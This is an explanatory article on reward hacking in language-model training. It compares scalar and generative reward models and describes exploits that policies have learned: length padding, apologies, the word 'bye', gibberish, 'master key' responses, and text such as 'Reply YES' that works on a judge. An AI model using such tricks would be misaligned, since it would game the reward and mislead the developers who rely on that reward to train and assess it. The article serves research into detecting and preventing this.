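# Reward hacking of generative reward models, and how it differs from hacking of scalar reward models

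## What are scalar and generative reward models, and what does it mean to hack one?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and training steers the language model towards answers that score well. Developers use reward models because no formula captures what makes a reply helpful or an argument sound, and people cannot grade every answer that a training run produces. A scalar reward model outputs the score directly as a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, such as "Yes" or "7", which software then converts into a score. Both kinds are imperfect measures of the quality that developers want, so a language model in training can learn to raise its score without answering any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

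### The training loop

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then to imitate good answers written by people. The third stage, reinforcement learning, uses a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this sequence.

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the language model being trained, which researchers call the policy, produces one or more answers. Because the policy picks its words partly at random, its answers to the same prompt differ. The reward model scores each answer. An update rule then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the updated policy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*,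 Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,200 updates over about 120 hours, with eight answers to each prompt. The loop never measures an answer's true quality, so the score is the only information about quality that reaches the policy.

Trainers often add a KL penalty to discourage the policy from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The penalty subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training objective. This divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.01, while Liu, Yu and colleagues left the penalty out by default because it brought no gain.

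### Scalar reward models

A standard scalar reward model is built from an ordinary language model. Engineers replace the final layer, which gives a probability for every possible next word, with a small layer that outputs one number. That number is a weighted sum of the values in the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer (4,096 values in LLaMA 7B).

The training data are comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer themselves. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores:

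$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer that the annotator preferred, *y_l* the other answer, and *r* the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher scorer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

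$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that adding five points to every answer's score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and there is no threshold above which an answer counts as good.

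For questions with right and wrong answers, developers can train a reward model on solutions labeled correct or incorrect instead of on comparisons. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) call this model a discriminative verifier in *Generative Verifiers*. It outputs a score *r* between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and its loss is −log *r* for a correct solution and −log(1 − *r*) for an incorrect one. It is still a scalar reward model because the network outputs the score directly, without generating text.

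### Generative reward models, and how text becomes a number

Zhang and colleagues proposed getting the same estimate from the words of a language model. Their system, GenRM, receives a problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next word. This basic version is similar to a scalar reward model. The discriminative verifier in the same paper also takes its number from the raw score of a single token, but uses a special token with no meaning in ordinary text. The larger difference is that GenRM can still generate text, so a variant called GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning) works through the solution line by line before answering Yes or No.

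The update rule requires a number, so every generative reward model comes with a way to convert its text into one. The simplest conversion maps a verdict to 1 or 0. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, the known correct answer and the policy's response, and outputs YES for a reward of 1 or NO for 0. Su and colleagues use the same kind of verdict, but also try a softer version in which the reward is based on the verdict's probability, so an acceptance with probability 0.6 would earn 0.6 instead of 1.

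Judges that grade on a scale allow a finer conversion. Liu, Yu and colleagues have their judges score each answer from 0 to 9, and take as the reward the expected score, which is the sum of each possible score times the probability that the judge gives it:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

A judge that assigns 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 gives a reward of 7.4, the probability-weighted average, although its most likely score is 7.

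Developers can also sample many verdicts from a judge that writes reasoning and combine them, since its reasoning and verdict can change with each attempt. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 pieces of reasoning. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add up scores from their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a critique and scores each answer from 1 to 10. With eight samples, the total ranges from 8 to 80, which can separate answers that would tie on a single score. Repeated sampling doesn't help an ordinary scalar model, because it returns the same number every time.

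Finally, a judge can compare answers with one another. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges that see two answers and pick the better one, and defined an answer's reward as its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the group's average reward is always one half, and one answer's reward can rise only if another's falls. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training with this judge took roughly six times as long as with a judge that scored answers singly. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues run each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. To save computation, they also tried picking one answer at random and comparing the others only with that one, which cuts the number of judgments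 for eight answers from 56 to 14.

How the judge's output is converted into a reward affects what a policy can gain by manipulating the judge. If the reward is 1 or 0, a misleading phrase gains nothing unless it changes the verdict. With an expected score or a "Yes" probability, a phrase that makes the judge slightly more favourable raises the reward slightly, so the policy can improve on it in small steps, much as it can against a scalar model.

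### Three separate choices

The label "generative" covers three design decisions that can be made separately. The first is whether the model outputs text or a number from a specially trained layer. The second is whether it writes out reasoning before giving a score. The third is whether it sees a reference answer, meaning the known correct answer to the question. Existing systems use most of the possible combinations.

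| System | Source of the reward | Written reasoning | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | learned number | no | no |
| Critique-out-Loud | learned number | yes | no |
| GenRM | probability of "Yes" | no | no |
| GenRM-CoT | average probability of "Yes" | yes | no |
| RM-7B | one-token verdict or its probability | no | yes |
| Seed-Verifier | YES or NO | no | yes |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | verdict | yes | yes |
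| DeepSeek-GRM | written scores, summed | yes | no |
| Rubric-aided Qwen3-14B | expected score | no | no (rubric instead) |

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) describes models that write a critique of the answer and then produce a learned number, so a reward model can reason in text without giving its verdict in text. Su and colleagues trained RM-7B, a verifier that is given the reference answer and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. DeepSeek-GRM has no reference answer. For each prompt, it writes principles stating what a good answer should do and uses them to critique the answers. The rubric-aided judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues uses a list of criteria that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote for each prompt. A rubric describes a good answer without supplying one, so it helps less than a reference answer and suits tasks such as creative writing, where no single answer is correct.

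The two Seed verifiers come from ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). Both see the reference answer, but only Seed-Thinking-Verifier uses reasoning. On 456 human-labelled examples, Seed-Verifier was right 82.7% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier 99.3%. This gap overstates what reasoning adds on ordinary answers, because ByteDance picked the examples from cases that Seed-Verifier could not handle stably. Some of the gap may also come from extra training, since ByteDance trained Seed-Thinking-Verifier with reinforcement learning alongside other mathematical tasks.

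Comparisons between scalar and generative models usually change even more factors at once. Whitehouse and colleagues write that scalar models are prone to reward hacking because they produce no reasoning. When they trained a small policy on hard-to-check mathematics without reference answers, it averaged 36.0% on five benchmarks with a scalar reward model and 43.4% with a reasoning judge. But the scalar model had 8 billion parameters and the judge had 32 billion, and they had trained the judge on answers from the policy it would score. They found that the judge's size and this matched training were both critical to the result. The experiment is good evidence for their whole recipe, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reasoning and how much from text output. Elsewhere, they isolated the effect of reference answers by training two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model,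 one with reference answers and one without.

### What counts as hacking

Reward hacking usually means obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task, which is how *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines it for coding agents. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this measurable for verifiers, the judges or programs that decide whether an answer is correct. It divides accepted answers into correct and incorrect ones, and uses the term reward hacking when the share of answers the verifier accepts rises while the share that are truly correct falls. Suppose a verifier accepts 45 of every 100 answers early in training, of which 40 are correct, and later accepts 90, of which 30 are correct. The reward has doubled, the number of correct answers has dropped by a quarter, and the share of accepted answers that are incorrect has risen from 11% to 67%.

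This definition is stricter than the common one. A policy that gains ten points of real accuracy and twenty points of undeserved acceptance has still become more correct, so the problem would show only in the hacked share. Both definitions also separate hacking from plain error. Every reward model misjudges some answers, and hacking begins when training makes those answers more common.

To detect reward hacking, an experimenter needs a measure of quality that the policy is not trained against, called a gold standard. It may be a rule, a panel of people or a stronger model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 questions drawn from the training set, and the researchers compared GPT-4o's grades with the reward from the verifier used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b both to label the training data for their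 judges and to grade the finished policies. If the reward keeps rising while the gold-standard score falls, the run has reached the stage called overoptimization. A language model used as the gold standard can also make mistakes, and it may wrongly approve the same answers as the training judge. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a check by people or by a program that computes the answer.

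For verifiers there is also a simpler statistic, the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong or empty answers that the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepts 30 out of 200 wrong answers has an FPR of 15%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show how the two combine when errors strike at random. Write ρ⁺ for the FPR and ρ⁻ for the false negative rate. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to

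$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, correct answers still receive 0.7 more reward than wrong ones on average, and the policy mostly just learns more slowly.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to trigger them. If a verifier wrongly accepts answers because they contain a certain phrase, for example, the policy can learn to write that phrase. Zhao and colleagues found that responses as short as a colon can trigger such errors, and named these responses "master keys". An FPR is therefore informative only if we know which answers it was measured on, since a verifier may have a low FPR on typical wrong answers and a very high one on a particular trick.

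A Bradley-Terry model has no direct equivalent of the FPR because it scores answers without accepting or rejecting them. One can count how often it ranks a wrong answer above a right one, or choose a cut-off score and compute an FPR, but that FPR depends on the cut-off. A fair comparison between scalar and generative reward models has to use rankings, or train policies against both and grade the policies by the same gold standard.

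### How one accepted answer moves the policy

Many of the training runs in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an update rule introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of *G* answers, and the reward model gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

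Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and limits the size of each change to keep the policy from changing abruptly.

If a verifier accepts one of eight answers, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.875, so the sample standard deviation is √(0.875/7), or about 0.354. The accepted answer gets (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected answer gets about −0.35. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.875, so each accepted answer gets about 0.35 and the rejected one gets about −2.47. Some versions divide by eight instead of seven, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does, which changes 2.47 to 2.65 and 0.35 to 0.38.

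GRPO does the same calculation whether or not the verifier was right, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If a policy samples eight answers to a prompt and only one earns reward, through a trick, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as it can for a group of that size. This is most likely on hard prompts, because honest answers to them seldom earn any reward to compete with the trick.

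A scalar reward model almost never produces exact ties, so nearly every group of answers changes the policy, even when the differences between scores are noise. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so if seven answers score 2.00 and one scores 2.01, the last still gets an advantage of about 2.47. When a verifier with 1-or-0 rewards gives all eight answers the same reward, that reward doesn't change the policy. This avoids some noise, but it also means that once all eight answers use the same successful trick, every advantage is zero and the reward can't steer the policy away from the trick.

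## How does a policy hack a scalar reward model?

When a policy trains against a scalar reward model, its answers usually improve for a while and then get worse, even as the model's score for them keeps rising. Researchers had often seen this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their experiment is still the baseline for work on scalar models, and others have since repeated its design with judges that write their verdicts.

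### The rise and fall of true quality

Human grading was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller scalar models, known as proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and graded the resulting answers with the gold standard.

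They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, an update rule older than GRPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the proxy's highest-scoring answer becomes the output. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from that of the original policy:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

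For best-of-*n*, the divergence under the root is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing among 1,000 answers therefore gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a distance *d* of about 2.4. The average gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how fast that improvement fades and reverses. Each method has its own fitted values. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve, α − 2β*d*, reaches zero at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25.

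| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from (approx.) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3.2 | 60,000 | 1.16 |

With these illustrative values, choosing among 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing among 1,400, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β*d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. Larger proxies helped in the same way, because β fell as the proxies grew, while a single α fitted the reinforcement learning runs for every proxy size.

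More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

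The best-of-*n* formula has stronger support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several on their data, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

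Both curves show averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can look quite different. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100 answers, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which the gold standard scored much lower. From 30,000, it selected one about potholes, which the gold standard scored slightly higher than "A sponge". The gold standard was evidently wrong here too, as any model used as a gold standard can be.

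How much optimization a given amount of data can support remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. Their gold standard had 70 billion parameters and their scalar proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

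$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once *K* passes the logarithm of *M*, up to constants, further optimization can't be expected to help because the data contain too little information about which answers are better. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, though these used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of the policy's answers instead of reinforcement learning.

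### Why the score and the quality separate

Part of the gap comes from simple noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality *X* plus an unrelated error *Z*, both normally distributed around zero. An answer with a high score is then likely to have both good quality and a lucky error, and its expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

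If quality and error have the same variance, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. With this kind of noise, high scores overestimate quality, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so the noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the annotators saw, and the extra length raises the score without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, though their curves fit it.

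*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence from a small experiment. The policy had to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 24, so an exact rule could serve as the gold standard. On kinds of puzzle that the training data covered, choosing the best of five answers with the learned reward model gave a correct answer 60% of the time, against 61.9% with the rule. On unfamiliar kinds, with 20 answers to choose from, the figures were 12.7% and 26.9%. The same weakness appeared in reinforcement learning, where training on the learned reward helped for 2,500 steps and then pushed accuracy below its starting level, while training on the exact rule kept improving the policy. The policy had only 124 million parameters, but the exact rule confirms that its answers got worse.

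### Length, style and apologies

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on web questions, technical questions and dialogue. On web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the paper compared answers of similar length before and after training. Higher reward at similar length accounted for only 2% of the gain on web questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions.

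They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the untrained policy in 56% of comparisons on web questions and 64% on dialogue, while the policy trained on the learned reward did so in 58% and 63%. The graders were language models, which may favour longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On web questions, choosing the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than the length formula did, yet won only 48% of the time. The results show that the policy learned little from these reward models beyond length, though not every added sentence was necessarily a hack, since a longer answer can also be more informative.

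Developers have since tried to remove this length bias, and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five scalar models on school mathematics, comparing wrong answers with short and long versions of correct ones. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long, so padding a correct solution could make it lose to a wrong one. All five also scored confident wrong answers above wrong answers that admitted uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The reward models also favoured or penalized the writing styles of particular language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models also favour redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

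A policy can exploit features that have no plausible connection to quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a reward model predicted whether users would react to a message with a heart. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Training raised the share of the policy's messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

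A policy can also exploit a reward model's preference for apologies. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologized persistently until training collapsed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of hacked answers that open with "I'm sorry" and are needlessly cautious. Both papers document the exploit, but neither reports how often it occurs, so the evidence is anecdotal, while the evidence on length comes from controlled experiments.

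### High scores for gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested whether a scalar reward model would give high scores to text that no reader could mistake for an answer, as well as to longer or more apologetic answers. They trained a language model with GRPO, but scrambled its output in a fixed way before the reward model scored it. Training could therefore explore meaningless text, guided only by the score.

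Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points, while gibberish averaged 33.6 with one method of scrambling and 43.8 with another. All 800 outputs from the second method beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen also scored gibberish higher, with averages of 16.9 and 14.8 against 8.1 for GPT-5's answers.

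Training produced particular patterns that the Llama model scores highly. The model does not reward strange text in general, since random tokens scored −3.4. The reward also did not always build up gradually. The gibberish from the first method scored about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens, but above 30 at its full 2,048 tokens.

An ordinary training run is less likely to find these patterns, because it starts from fluent text and often includes a KL penalty. This experiment started from scrambled text and had no penalty. The result shows that a reward model can rank ordinary answers very well and still make enormous errors on other text, and that a search can find those errors using only the model's scores.

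### Do reward models use the question?

Because gibberish can score highly, it is unclear what determines a reward model's score for an ordinary answer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using models that score mathematical solutions by their likely correctness. They changed or removed parts of the input, then used the scores to choose the best of several solutions. This was a static audit, meaning they tested fixed answers and trained no policy.

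Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models they tested mainly score whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it solves the problem. On four benchmarks, the policy averaged 64.4% without a reward model and 67.4% when a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was used to choose the best of 16 solutions. Hiding the question from the reward model lowered the average only to 67.2%, while pairing each solution with the wrong question lowered it to 64.7%, removing nearly all the gain.

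However, the second result shows that these models do use the question when it is there. A model that ignored it would have given each solution the same score whatever question was attached. Solutions also tend to repeat the problem's numbers and goal, which may be why hiding the question has so little effect.

The effect was larger with one of the Llama-based reward models. When it chose among eight solutions, a weaker policy's score rose from 24.8% to 35.2%. The score rose only to 32.2% when the reward model wasn't shown the question, and fell to 24.0% when it was shown a mismatched one. These Llama models may not be scalar, since the work that introduced them is titled *An implementation of generative PRM*, so the Skywork results are more reliable evidence about scalar models. They suggest that a policy could gain reward from a solution that is coherent but subtly wrong, though only a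 training run could show whether it learns to do so.

### The profile to compare against

Researchers often describe hacking of scalar reward models as a gradual drift, driven by a graded score and by errors specific to one trained model. The evidence is stronger for some of these three features than for others.

Gradual drift is the best-measured form of this hacking. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves for proxy reward models of many sizes, and the arithmetic puzzles showed a similar rise and fall when answers were scored by an exact rule. But smooth averages can hide abrupt changes on single questions, and some runs fail quickly. In the puzzle experiment, accuracy fell rapidly to zero when Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed all restraints on the policy. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which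 theirs could not.

A scalar reward model is designed to give graded scores. Researchers usually also assume that small changes to an answer cause small changes in its score, so that a policy can improve a trick step by step. Experiments by Singhal and colleagues support this assumption for length, whose correlation with reward ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. The assumption doesn't always hold, though, since the gibberish scores jumped suddenly.

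The claim that errors are specific to one reward model has the weakest support. Fein and colleagues did find that the direction of length bias differs between models, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite an earlier method, Adv-RM, that searches for answers which one reward model scores highly and others do not. But all five models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones, so a policy that learned false confidence from one would probably also earn higher scores from the others. The gibberish experiments don't settle the question, because the researchers attacked each reward model separately and did not report whether gibberish that scored highly on one also scored highly on another.

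## Why might a judge that writes its verdict fail in different ways?

A judge that answers only YES or NO and a network that outputs a number use almost the same arithmetic in their final layers. Anyone who expects policies to hack the two kinds of reward model differently therefore has to explain why.

### The same calculation in the final layer

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide a language model into two parts. The main network reads a sequence of tokens and produces a list of numbers *h*, called the hidden state. A final matrix holds one row of weights, *w_v*, for every token *v* in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the hidden state gives that token's raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

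$$z_v = w_v \cdot h, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities of YES and NO have the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one by the other:

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = e^{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}$$

Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of YES against NO:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

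The difference *w*_yes − *w*_no is a fixed list of weights with the same length as *h*. A scalar reward model computes *u* · *h*, where *u* is a learned list of that length. If *u* equals *w*_yes − *w*_no, and both models have the same main network and input, the scalar model's score equals the judge's log-odds of YES over NO. For example, logits of 3.1 for YES and 1.1 for NO give log-odds of 2, so the matching scalar model would output 2. If YES and NO are the only plausible tokens, YES has a probability of 88%.

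Razin and colleagues also found that scalar models and yes/no judges learn in similar ways. They calculated how one training step on a pair of answers changes the score of another answer, with the main network held fixed. In both, the change depends mainly on how well the answers' hidden states align. The exact words matter much more for an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how probable a language model finds its tokens. But in a yes/no judge, unlike a scalar model, a step that lowers a bad answer's score can sometimes raise a similar answer's score. The analysis also concerns accuracy on fixed answers, whereas training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model misjudges.

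Any difference in how the two kinds fail must therefore come from one of four places:

- **Training.** The two models may learn from different data or with different losses. The weights for YES and NO also start with the meaning that the language model has already learned, while a scalar model's final layer is new.
- **The prompt.** A judge may see instructions, a rubric, a reference answer or a competing answer. A judge that reads answers in pairs can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a model that scores each answer separately.
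- **Rounding.** Software may turn the log-odds into a reward of 1 or 0.
- **Text written before the verdict.** The log-odds are still a linear function of the last hidden state, but that state now depends on reasoning that the judge has just written.

### The original case for generative verifiers

In the first papers on generative reward models, researchers expected most of the benefit to come from written reasoning, and their results agree with the derivation. Zhang and colleagues found that GenRM without reasoning did about as well as their discriminative verifier, or slightly better, while the version with reasoning, GenRM-CoT, did clearly better. In one example, a solution to a word problem counted one $10 subscription instead of two by missing the word "each". The discriminative verifier scored this wrong solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT checked it line by line, found the mistake and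 scored it 0.0015.

GenRM-CoT's advantage over the discriminative verifier was largest on problems harder than those in training. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school mathematics. When used to choose the best of 32 solutions to elementary questions, GenRM-CoT gave 91.1% accuracy and the discriminative verifier gave 90.6%. On college mathematics, the figures were 56.1% and 53.0%.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, reached a similar conclusion with judges that choose between two answers. They trained several reward models on the same general-purpose comparisons. On new comparisons of the same kind, the Bradley-Terry model, the non-reasoning judge and the best reasoning judge all scored around 73% to 74%. On RewardBench, a public test with other kinds of comparison, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the non-reasoning judge 78.9%. After training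 on mathematics, code and logic, the reasoning judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the non-reasoning judge 70.8%, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance.

However, reasoning helped only with suitable training. The best judge learned from its own attempts by comparing reasoning that led to right verdicts with reasoning that led to wrong ones. Another judge learned to imitate justifications written by a model that had been given the right verdict. It matched the best judge on familiar comparisons but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench.

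Neither paper trained a policy against its judge. Choosing the best of 32 solutions is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 by the formula that Gao and colleagues used. Mahan and colleagues left the question of reward hacking to future work, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with reinforcement learning. The original case for generative reward models therefore rests on their accuracy on answers from policies that had not been trained against the judge.

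Six mechanisms could make generative judges fail differently once a policy optimizes against them, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could refute.

### A yes/no reward gives no slope to climb

Suppose the log-odds of YES for a wrong answer are −4, a probability of 1.8%, and adding a certain phrase raises them to −2, a probability of 12%. A reward equal to the probability rises too, while a reward rounded to 0 or 1 stays at 0.

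With a rounded reward, the policy must produce a complete exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. A policy that writes a working exploit once in 10,000 answers has a 55% chance of writing at least one over 1,000 prompts with eight answers each. If the other seven answers to the same prompt get zero reward, GRPO then reinforces the exploit strongly.

If this mechanism is right, hacking should begin suddenly, and sooner for patterns that the untrained policy already writes fairly often. A pattern's exposure is that frequency multiplied by the judge's false positive rate for the pattern. The policy should not discover tricks that it never writes, even if they would work well. If the reward is instead the same judge's probability of YES, hacking should be more gradual.

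The contrast is weaker for a judge that samples its verdict at random. In the example above, such a judge would accept the answer 1.8% of the time without the phrase and 12% of the time with it, so the slope returns, though with a lot of noise. Using the verifier's confidence as the reward, as Su and colleagues do to give the policy more stable and informative feedback, would also restore the slope.

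### The answer can pass for something else

A generative judge reads the policy's answer in a longer text that usually also contains the question, grading instructions and a request for a verdict. The network does not strictly separate the answer from the rest. The policy could therefore write a sentence that works as an instruction ("Reply YES"), an evaluation ("This solution has been checked and is correct") or extra context, such as a misstatement of the question.

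A scalar model also reads the answer as text, and might give a higher score to an answer that praises itself. But its prompt often has no grading instructions to imitate, and its training did not teach it to follow instructions when producing a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places manipulation of a judge in the same class as exploiting the blind spots of a learned reward model, so it does not treat such manipulation as unique to generative judges.

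If the judge is responding to the meaning of the added text, a paraphrase or translation should work about as well as the original, but the same words in random order should not. Clearly marking where the answer begins and ends should also make the added text less effective. A scalar model built from the same language model and trained on the same data should be harder to fool with such text. A high score for gibberish would suggest a different kind of error, since gibberish has no meaning for the judge to misread.

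### The judge can solve the problem and grade its own solution

A language model that can judge a solution can often produce one too. Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers to do both by adding correct solutions to the training data. This made the verifiers better at verification on every task they tried, although adding too many solutions made them worse.

If the policy writes only an opening such as "Let's solve this step by step", a judge that writes out its reasoning may continue from there, reach the correct answer itself and then accept the policy's response. The policy would then earn the reward without solving anything.

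Such a judge should accept empty answers more often on problems it can solve than on problems it can't, and researchers have since tested this prediction. The effect should also be stronger when the judge has space to write out a solution before its verdict.

However, verification doesn't always involve solving. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models separated valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, but could not generate a single valid route. This shows that a language model can learn to check solutions without being able to find them, although these models were not yes/no judges.

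### Similar judges may share errors

Many generative judges are general-purpose language models that developers prompt, with little or no extra training. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that rewards from an AI judge carry over the judge's blind spots and language biases. If several judges come from the same base model, or from models trained on similar text, the same trick may fool all of them.

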